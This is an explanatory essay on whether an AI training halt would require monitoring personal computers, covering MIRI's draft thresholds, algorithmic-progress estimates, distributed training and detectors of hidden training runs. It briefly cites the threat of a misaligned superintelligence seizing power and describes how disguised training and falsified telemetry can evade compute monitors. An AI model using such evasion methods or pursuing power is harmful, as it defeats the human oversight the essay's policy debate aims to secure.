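# Civil-liberties objections to an AI halt that would require monitoring personal computers

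## Why a limit on AI training raises the question of personal computers

A halt on AI development is an enforced international stop to training AI models beyond a set limit. It would last until people know how to safely build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No country has adopted such a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, has published a full draft agreement. Under it, governments would monitor data centres and large stocks of specialised chips, but not home computers.

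Critics doubt that personal computers could stay outside the limit for good. Training methods improve, so making the same AI takes less computing power each year, and eventually a home computer might be enough. A government determined to prevent that AI would then want to know what people do on their own computers. Some people who fear superintelligence, including MIRI's researchers, also reject that prospect.

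### Why advocates want a halt, and why they count chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the MIRI draft), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain that companies make AI with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its output improves. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the model will do in a situation unlike its training. They warn that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently take power from humanity, and they see no sign that developers will solve this problem before building one. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. They argue that even a 10 percent chance is reason enough to stop.

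Others think the danger is much smaller. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, put the risk of catastrophe from this sort of technical failure at 1 to 2 percent in the discussion under her essay against a pause, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). This disagreement matters because the size of the danger affects how much intrusion anyone could justify to avert it.

Scher and colleagues would prefer a law that forbids dangerous models based on what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, and they want to stop before a dangerous one exists. They therefore limit the computing power used in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls this a useful proxy for a model's capabilities, and the European Union's AI Act already contains a threshold of this kind. Hardware is also easier to control than software. MIRI's *Summary*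 of the draft notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that come only from the Dutch firm ASML.

The rules depend on technical terms such as training and inference. Training produces a model. Software runs data through the model, measures its errors and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A hobbyist might train a small model to sort family photographs by who is in them. Inference means running a model after training. When a student asks a chatbot to check an essay, the chatbot runs inference, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

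Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation with two numbers, such as multiplying 1.4 kilos of apples by the price per kilo. Each limit in MIRI's draft is a one followed by 22 or 24 zeros, in FLOP.

An H100-equivalent measures computing speed relative to the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second in a standard number format and cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. MIRI puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a typical home computer counts as a tenth to a third of an H100-equivalent. FLOP measure the total amount of computation, and a fixed number of FLOP takes half as long on twice the hardware.

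Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets people reach a given capability with less training compute. If the hobbyist's photo-sorter took nine nights to train last year, and an equally good one takes three nights on the same machine this year, that is a threefold gain. Scher and colleagues take the same yearly rate from the historical record.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

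The draft, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, sorts training runs by size. The times in the last column are for 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed in a fast, low-precision format, an assumption the draft calls realistic but optimistic.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Less than 7.3 days |
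| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | More than 2 years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden | More than 73 days |

Post-training is any training after a model's initial training, and it includes all new training of models older than the agreement. The rule exists because people already have copies of powerful open-weight models, whose developers have published the parameters. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to stop people from making large modifications to those copies, but not from using them.

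These limits are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. The drafters deliberately set it low, partly to leave a margin for algorithmic progress.

A second rule bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would make up the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Chips in separate buildings count toward the same limit if they work together over a network, or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, a threshold chosen because home internet connections are slower.

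None of this involves monitoring ordinary home computers. The draft does not require owners to install software on them, register them or open them to inspection. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to track sales of chips above one H100-equivalent, to notice anyone assembling a large cluster. The drafters considered compulsory registration of all such chips but left it out. They also say that nobody would cross the hardware limit by accident with a few old gaming consoles. By MIRI's ratio, a single home computer would need one to three centuries to reach 10^24 FLOP, even if it had enough memory.

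By the same arithmetic, a home computer would take one to three years to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and a run of that size needs approval wherever it takes place. An enthusiast willing to run a computer for that long could therefore break the law at home, but nobody would be monitoring home computers for it. MIRI accurately describes the thresholds as excluding "most household and personal use", since they would still cover a run like this.

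If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body could immediately change the training thresholds or the permitted size of a cluster. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Scher and colleagues mention that the parties might have to adopt a limit of 8 H100-equivalents. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents, with a note that this is twice what the book treats as clearly safe.

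### The objection in five premises

Put in full, the argument from a cap on data centres to a watch on homes has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. An effective halt must lower its training threshold as methods improve. If the threshold stayed at 10^24 FLOP, people could lawfully train a more capable model every year.
2. The threshold then reaches personal computers, meaning any computing device that a private person owns and controls, phones and home servers included. At that point one such machine, or a few, could train a model that the halt exists to prevent.
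3. Enforcing the threshold there requires pervasive surveillance: monitoring that covers nearly everyone and does not depend on individual suspicion. Almost every household has a computer, and from the outside a forbidden training run may look like any other heavy use.
4. Such surveillance is illegitimate, or dangerous in itself.
5. Therefore governments should reject the halt now.

The first premise can seem odd to people who know how training thresholds work elsewhere. Epoch AI warns that a growing number of models will exceed any fixed threshold, so regulators must either handle more models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it makes sense for a regulator who wants to supervise the most advanced models of the day. But a halt is meant to keep a particular level of capability from existing anywhere, and algorithmic progress means that reaching that level takes less computing power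 over time.

Halt advocates concede part of this argument. Scher and colleagues write that if the trend continues, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and watching data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and add that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". But they deny that the trend has to continue, since their draft would also ban the research behind it. The third premise can be challenged differently. Monitoring a device means collecting information about what it or its user does. A government might instead restrict what the device can do, for instance by having manufacturers sell chips that cannot train AI.

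The fifth premise requires the largest inferential step. It rejects a cap on data centres today because of surveillance that would come later, perhaps decades from now. A person could accept the first four premises and still want a halt that ends when the threshold falls low enough to cover personal computers. To justify rejecting the halt now, the critic needs a further claim about how states behave once they have committed to one.

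The fourth premise contains two separate complaints. The first is that monitoring everyone's private computer would be illegitimate because the state would be watching people it has no reason to suspect. This would wrong them even if the monitoring worked perfectly and no official misused any files. On this view, safeguards would reduce the wrong but not remove it. A critic who makes this complaint may think that no threat could justify such monitoring, or that only a very large and well-established one could, in which case the disputed odds of catastrophe matter a great deal.

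The other objection is that the surveillance would be dangerous, because a government or bloc of governments that could see into every computer might use that power to crush opposition and make its rule permanent. This is a prediction, so evidence about how institutions behave counts for or against it, and good safeguards might answer it. It also weighs one catastrophe against another, as Belrose did when she concluded that a global moratorium, if it succeeded, would be more likely to bring lasting tyranny than to save the world from misaligned AI. She was worried about the global government she thought enforcement would need, which is a broader concern than the inspection of personal computers. Someone can share that concern without thinking that privacy is inviolable.

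### How the argument developed

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide stop to large training runs. He wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He also wrote "Track all GPUs sold". GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI runs, are in gaming computers as well as data centres, though a record of who bought a chip does not show what the buyer does with it. Later that year Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI, in which Belrose warned that enforcement would get harder as training hardware became cheaper and smaller. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that people would eventually be able to train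 an AI on anything, and that governments would then have to ban all computing, restrict it ever more severely or accept AI. He did not expect this to lead to dictatorship, because he thought the public would abandon a ban once it interfered with laptops and gaming rigs. MIRI's draft of November 2025 gave the falling cap a starting value and acknowledged where it might end. The dispute resumed in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a recommendation known as Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, which is less than a halt. Critics still called it an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Alexander collected these phrases in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* and disputed them, arguing that the rules fall mainly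 on chip factories and data centres. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) saw the threat in the data centres themselves, where governments would gain physical access to most of the world's AI use. A reader of Astral Codex Ten was worried about machines at home, and could support the rules only if they applied to hardware too powerful to run there and if that line was "not some fixed benchmark that tech advancement will eventually outpace". Yudkowsky's falling cap would not meet that condition, because the line would have to rise as home computers improve.

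## When a falling training threshold would reach personal computers

Yudkowsky did not say how fast governments should lower the cap. Scher and colleagues assume threefold progress each year, which means the smallest chip cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks by two-thirds each year. They don't say when consumer computers would become dangerous, but their numbers allow a rough estimate.

### The arithmetic of a falling limit

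Suppose a limit starts at L and falls by a factor of r every year. It comes down to a home computer of size H after

years = ln(L / H) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. MIRI's draft allows 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities. Take a high-end gaming card worth 0.2 H100-equivalents, which is inside the range of a tenth to a third that MIRI gives for consumer hardware. The limit is then 80 times the card. Dividing by three four times over gives a reduction of 81, so at threefold progress the limit reaches one card in about four years. At sixfold progress it takes about 2.4 years.

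The choice of graphics card makes little difference. With threefold progress a year, the threshold would reach personal computers in 3.5 years if a typical card has a third of an H100's performance, and in 4.6 years if it has a tenth.

The same formula works for the training threshold of 10^24 FLOP. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s need two years to perform that many operations, and our gaming card would need 160 years. The threshold would fall to what the card can perform in one year, about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, after 4.6 years if progress is threefold per year, or after 2.8 years if it is sixfold. The training run itself would then take another year.

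The two answers differ because the hardware limit is about speed, while the training threshold is about total computation, which also depends on how long the machine runs. The calculation allowed the 16 H100s two years and the card one. If the card also had two years, the answers would match. But very long runs make little sense when methods are improving threefold a year, because any run that would take more than about eleven months would finish sooner if its owner waited for better methods before starting.

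These dates mark when a home graphics card could train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP on the day the agreement starts, which is some way short of superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took four or five times as much compute as the draft would allow, and anyone can already download them. A hobbyist who trained an equally capable model at home in 2030 would break the law without adding much to the danger.

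Suppose instead that the capability the halt is meant to prevent would take 10^27 FLOP with the starting year's methods. That is somewhat more than the largest models of 2025 used, going by the comparisons in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At threefold annual progress, the threshold could stay at 10^24 FLOP for 6.3 years before a lawful run could produce the forbidden capability. It would then have to fall, and would reach the gaming card about 10.9 years after the start. At sixfold progress, the figures are 3.9 and 6.7 years. The first premise, that the threshold must come down if methods keep improving, is therefore correct, but a limit with a wide safety margin doesn't have to start falling at once.

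Other factors bring the date forward. Home hardware also improves. If gaming cards got 30 percent faster each year, the four years in the first example would become 3.2. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would take 1.8 years off the threefold schedule, perhaps with little warning. They also worry that some approach other than deep learning could need far less computing power, in which case the formula would not apply.

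### How fast training methods improve

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues measured how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next token, a word or piece of a word. Their equation relates prediction error to the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They treat a given amount of either as equivalent to a larger amount in an earlier year, and the yearly growth in that equivalent amount is their measure of progress. The estimate covers only initial training and leaves out post-training, including the kind that teaches recent models to reason at length before answering.

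*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, uses test scores instead of prediction error. It puts models that took different tests on one capability scale, then estimates how much of their improvement came from extra compute and how much from better methods and data. Epoch AI's summary is that the training compute needed for the same capability falls about sixfold each year. The estimate ranges from 2 to 50 times across model families, largely because Epoch AI estimated the link between compute and capability from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

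As a check, the paper also looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The median reduction was tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 400-fold, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example of how badly it can fail. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Repeating that reduction every month for a year would give a 244-million-fold improvement.

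The highest estimate comes from MIRI itself. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025, Aaron Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given test score had fallen. The median across score levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weightings was about 60-fold. His overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make this speed plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute and did better on the tests.

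A commenter objected that Scher's results for single score levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests the method is unreliable. Newer models may also be better trained for the tests. Although the two disagreed about the method, their forecasts for one score level over the following year were closer, as the commenter expected roughly a 13-fold fall and Scher a 20-fold fall.

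The table gives the years each rate implies. The last two columns compare a starting threshold with one year's work by the gaming card.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | From 16 H100-equivalents | From 10^24 FLOP | From 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.0 years | 4.6 years | 10.9 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2.4 years | 2.8 years | 6.7 years |
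| Epoch AI, best guess after reviewing the literature | 10× | 1.9 years | 2.2 years | 5.2 years |
| Scher, median | 16× | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 4.3 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 60× | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |

The bottom rows may be less alarming than they look, because Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the training compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Later developers have an advantage because they know the capability is possible, may have learned how the first developer achieved it, and can use the first model as a teacher. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and needed 3 percent of the teacher's training compute.

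Under a halt, people could still train new models on the outputs of existing ones, so the compute needed for today's capabilities might keep falling at something like Scher's rate. But there is no superintelligence to distill from, and Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed for known capabilities without making higher ones possible. The fast rates therefore apply to the 10^24 column, where the models already exist. They are probably much too high for the 10^27 column, which is closer to what the halt is about.

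Even the slower rates come from a period when companies were rapidly scaling up, and some improvements help mainly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study that Epoch AI reviews, compared the transformer with an older design and found that the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total saving from the older design to a modern transformer exceeds 20,000-fold, most of it from two innovations. If this is right, a cap on compute would itself slow progress, and a person with one gaming card would gain less from new methods than a data centre would. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, though, so it is weak evidence. Better training data may explain much of the recent progress instead, and a compute cap would do less to prevent improvements in data.

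### Training from scratch on one machine

People who fear dangerous AI on home computers may mean any of three situations: one machine training a model from scratch, many machines training one together, or one machine running a model someone else trained. The formula describes only the first, and it leaves out memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory (Osman, 2026, *The Desktop Frontier*). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 21 of these cards, and training needs additional memory for each parameter. The owner could keep most of the model in slower memory and swap pieces in and out, but training would then take far longer than the formula implies.

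Someone training at home would more likely settle for a small model. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens across several sites, using 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A year on our gaming card provides a tenth of that, enough to train a model with one billion parameters on the same amount of text. Epoch AI rates even INTELLECT-1 as roughly equal to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small programming model of the same period. Data would also limit the home trainer. Raw web text is easy to get, but AI companies spend billions on the specialised data that may explain much of the recent progress.

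Internet bandwidth doesn't limit training on a single machine, because the machine doesn't need to exchange data with others. Memory isn't a permanent barrier either. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat a model with more than twice as many parameters, so the memory needed for a given capability is also falling. But by Scher's figures, training it took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take the gaming card about 125 years. The second premise is plausible in the long run if progress continues, but four years is too soon for anything resembling superintelligence. A decade or more is easier to defend, though the date could be much earlier or later.

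### Pooling many machines over the internet

Pooled computers could reach the draft's limits much sooner. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train a model together over the internet. Only the second involves home computers, and its main difficulty is bandwidth, because machines that train one model together must keep exchanging updates. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits a second and calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way, with no special techniques, would take 5,000 years.

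Researchers have found ways around much of this. In a method called DiLoCo, each machine works alone for up to 500 steps before it shares anything, which cuts communication 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Other techniques compress the updates, or split the model so that graphics cards with little memory can each hold a part. Working separately is less efficient, though. Going from one group of machines to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and by Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single data centre.

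Epoch AI still thinks it unlikely that such projects will catch up with the frontier this decade. In late 2025, their largest completed runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the biggest models, although they had been growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the frontier. But a halt would stop the frontier from advancing, so the relevant comparison is with a fixed limit. Templar, the largest active network Epoch AI found, was performing 9 × 10^17 operations a second, fast enough to pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 13 days. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, was nearly three times as fast at its peak and could have performed 20 times that limit in 100 days.

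A pool of computers can already do what MIRI's draft forbids, with no further algorithmic progress. Many of the machines in these networks are professional hardware, and a project that recruits thousands of strangers is hard to keep secret. The authorities might therefore find it without looking inside anyone's computer. A smaller, more discreet group would be harder to notice. About 160 gaming cards could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year if slow communication between them wasted no computing time, and several hundred might be enough in practice.

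*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps growing, authorities could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs. It also quotes a critic, Mueller, who says AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's networked computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. His claim seems too strong for today's distributed training pools, which are large and mostly public. It would fit better if a few dozen ordinary machines were ever enough.

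### Running or modifying a model that already exists

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a dangerous model could reach homes quickly once released. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single RTX 5090 graphics card matched the performance of the world's leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the true lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models often tune them for particular tests.

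More recent evidence covers open-weight models of any size, including some too large for most people to run at home. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. This supports the suspicion that public scores overstate how capable open models are. Osman, who works on running AI locally, forecast in 2026 that a model running on one RTX 5090 graphics card would match GLM 5.2, a leading open model, in about 18 months. With Epoch AI's four months added, home hardware would trail the frontier by nearly two years. The lag for home computers is therefore probably between six months and two years.

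Under a halt, home hardware would also keep catching up with the best models already released, since no new frontier models would appear, for as long as people kept finding ways to shrink the existing ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance had been falling five- to tenfold a year. This is the cost of running models, so it is weak evidence about the training threshold, but it suggests that any capability available to the public soon becomes cheap to use.

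Modifying a model falls between training and running. The draft forbids post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which is 16 years' work for the gaming card. After about two and a half years of threefold annual progress, the card could do the equivalent in one year, well before it could match a 10^24 run from scratch. Post-training is also easier to spread across many homes, because much of it consists of having the model attempt problems and scoring the attempts, which separate machines can do with little communication. Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing machines this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

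MIRI's researchers think the release of advanced models could also lead to monitoring of home computers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that consumer computers would "hopefully" stay exempt unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous work comes to need very little compute. Their list of possible measures includes limits on sales of gaming cards and compulsory monitoring of certain hardware, though they say the technology for this has not even reached the prototype stage. The draft restricts research to try to prevent the second situation. It can avoid the first only if the halt begins before anyone releases a dangerous model, so a critic who mainly worries about home surveillance has a reason to want the halt sooner.

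## What monitoring a personal computer could involve

Monitoring home computers could mean that shops record who buys graphics cards, or that police seize computers to examine them. The third premise of the objection, that enforcement would require pervasive surveillance, does not distinguish between such measures, which differ in what they reveal and in whether they would work. The table lists them roughly from least to most intrusive.

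| Measure | What the authority learns | What the owner loses | Could it detect a forbidden run on one machine? | Innocent people it would flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of buyers | Who bought which chips | Anonymous purchase | No | Few, mainly studios and labs that buy many cards |
| Electricity and network records | When a home uses power and data | Privacy about daily routine | Not reliably | Many heavy users |
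| Hardware that attests its software | Which software the machine runs | Freedom to change that software unnoticed | Possibly, if the hardware resists tampering | People who install their own systems |
| Software that reports activity | How hard the machine works, and when | Privacy about computer use | Often, if the readings are genuine | Possibly millions |
| Inspection of files | Everything on the machine | Confidentiality of private documents | Sometimes | People with lawful AI models |
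| Home search | Everything in the home | Privacy at home, perhaps the computer | Usually | Nearly everyone searched, if a poor detector chose them |

### Why training is hard to recognise

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which are grids of numbers. Games, video editing and scientific simulation use much the same arithmetic on the same chips, so an observer learns little from seeing that a graphics card is busy.

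Training repeats a distinctive cycle. After each output, the software works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and then updates the parameters. Inference skips both steps. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that working backwards takes about twice as much computation as producing the output, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even though the other work included plain matrix multiplication. The parameter update was the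 easiest part to spot, because the chip's power use briefly drops during it.

The halt would forbid only large training runs, but a hobbyist training a small photo-sorter goes through the same steps as someone breaking the law. To tell the two apart, an authority would have to add up how much training each machine did over months. It also couldn't judge the purpose of the training from the hardware. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

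### Records of purchases, electricity and network traffic

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want sellers of AI computing power to check their customers' identities and a global registry to track chips from the factory onwards. A report on tamper-proof chips, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests a lighter measure for gaming cards, asking distributors for proof that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. Either measure would help to find someone gathering the roughly 160 cards needed to complete a 10^24 FLOP run in a year, but once one card is enough, the registry would only list everyone who owns one.

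Power companies already record how much electricity each home uses. Training BLOOM, a large language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A top gaming card running non-stop uses roughly 14 kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as charging an electric car for two hours. A small heater could produce the same steady load. Even in large facilities, power use alone is not enough to distinguish training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

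The electrical current sensor does much better because it takes ten million readings a second from a single chip. It was still about 95 percent accurate at 38,000 readings a second, but a household meter typically records the whole home's total about every half hour. To get comparable data, an authority would have to put a sensor inside every computer, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect their method to need continuous on-site monitoring.

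Internet providers can see how much data a home sends, when, and where it goes, even if encryption hides the contents. These records could help to find computers that are training a model together, because they exchange updates over the internet, but a computer training alone sends no updates. Its owner might download training data, but a trillion tokens of text is about four terabytes, which a family that streams a lot of video could use in a few months. The authority would also learn when every household is awake, when it goes on holiday and which online services it uses.

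### Computers that report on their owners

With attestation, a chip signs a statement of what software the machine is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can check the signature without seeing the owner's files. Attestation depends on secure boot, which checks each piece of software before the machine starts it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) requires that nobody can discreetly disable secure boot, and counts switching it off as tampering. That rule makes sense for AI chips in data centres, but if it applied to home computers, people who switched off secure boot to install an operating system of their choice would become suspects.

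Many existing computers could not support the strongest forms of attestation, which use a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that even the owner's software cannot read or alter. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper about proving that a training process protected people's data, points out that the RTX 4090, a popular gaming card, doesn't have one. The paper proposes pairing such cards with ordinary processors that do. A similar design might bring some older computers into a halt's verification system, but their owners would have to cooperate. Scher and colleagues note that chip owners could decline to update their firmware, the basic software that controls a chip.

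Software could instead report continuously to the authority on what the machine does. Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari tested a less intrusive version. Once a second, they took nine readings that Nvidia cards already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which exposes files or code. They tested nine chip models, three of them consumer cards. In ordinary use, their detector caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. When people who had studied the detector disguised their training in new ways, it caught between 43 and 87 percent.

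These readings only partly protect privacy, because they would still show when someone is using the computer and how heavily. Finer measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from physical traces of a running language model.

The results also assume that the readings are genuine. An owner who controls the software could send false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari call for chips that protect the readings, a signed connection to the authority, and secure boot for the monitoring program. Reporting software therefore needs hardware that the computer's owner cannot override, which helps to explain why Scher and colleagues call it "unclear whether consumer computers even could be monitored". A colleague of theirs has since helped to show that software can recognise training on a gaming card, but it is much less certain that an authority could trust readings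 from millions of machines that other people control.

### How many innocent households a detector would flag

Suppose one of 100 million home computers is running a forbidden training run, and a detector gives a false alarm for 0.1 percent of innocent machines. It would flag about 100,000 innocent households. Even if the detector never missed a violator, the chance that any flagged household was guilty would be about 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 violators, that chance would be about 1 in 100. To flag only 100 innocent households, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

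The detector that Rahman and Tajdari built falls far short of that. At its 3.06 percent rate, it would flag about three million of the 100 million machines. This estimate is rough, because they tested the detector on short samples of activity and each home computer would supply thousands of samples a year. The non-training work in their tests was mostly inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idling, which is not how most households use a graphics card. An authority could require stronger evidence before flagging a machine, but it would then miss more training.

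False alarms often have lasting causes, so repeating the check would not always remove them. Someone who renders animations every night could set off the detector every night. If false alarms were random and occurred at a rate of 0.1 percent, two independent checks would leave about 100 innocent households under suspicion, and three would probably leave none. The detector would also keep flagging lawful hobbyists, and it would be right to, since it only determines whether a card is training a model.

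An authority could check a random sample of machines instead. If there are n guilty machines and inspectors check a fraction p of all machines, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* applies this to newly made chips. Inspecting one chip in 1,000 gives a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single compromised chip. Spot checks can therefore work against a project that needs thousands of chips, but to reliably catch a single home computer by monitoring, an authority would have to monitor nearly all of them. This strongly supports the third premise.

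### Opening files and searching homes

After the detector flags 100,000 households, officials still have to find the guilty one. They could inspect the files on each computer, remotely or by demanding a copy, but they would see letters, photographs and medical records along with any AI model. A model is a large file of numbers, and officials couldn't tell from it how much computing power was used to train it. Software could compare the file with a list of banned models, but the list would not include newly trained ones. Training code and logs would be better evidence, if the owner had kept them.

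A home search would settle more cases, because investigators could examine all the hardware and question the owner, but it would be slow. If each search took two officers a full day, 100,000 searches would occupy about 900 officers for a year, and nearly all would find nothing. Even if courts allowed it, police could not search every home. They would need a faster way to identify suspects, and if that method were inaccurate, most of the people they searched would be innocent.

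### Proving compliance without revealing data

Shavit's 2023 proposal was an early attempt to verify training limits without exposing anyone's data. Firmware on each data-centre chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters. The owner would keep a record of the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and they and the owner would securely rerun parts of the recorded training to check that it produced the snapshots. Shavit deliberately left out personal computers. He wrote that enforcing rules about small models through hardware would require policing citizens' use of their own computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

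Later designs put more of the checking into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the report on tamper-proof chips, places each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. Together, these processors could certify that training a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. Trying to open the enclosure would wipe the signing key and could permanently disable the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part, works through an example of counting FLOP across several chips and proposes an open-source design, which would let outsiders check what the device does.

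A much simpler counter might be enough for home computers at first. The gaming card used in the earlier estimates can perform about 6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year of continuous work. If a forbidden run would take that whole year, the device would only have to report whether the card had exceeded, say, 5 × 10^21 FLOP that year. Someone who plays games for four hours a day uses at most a sixth of the card's capacity, so this report would clear almost every gamer and reveal very little else. But if methods improved threefold a year, after about 20 months the forbidden run would also need only a sixth of the card's yearly capacity. The counter could then no longer distinguish training from gaming by the amount of computation, so it would have to recognise training itself and would sometimes make errors.

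Tampering is a harder problem. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, it is sufficient for verification that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. At home, one compromised device might be enough to defeat the monitoring. Someone also has to look for evidence of tampering, and the third part of the paper describes random on-site inspections of registered devices. For personal computers, this would mean inspectors visiting people's homes rather than auditing data centres.

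The security of sealed hardware is also uncertain. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's version of a trusted execution environment, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that protections designed for data centres may not work elsewhere. Home computers are easier to monitor in one respect, because current technology is better at verifying work on one chip than across a large cluster.

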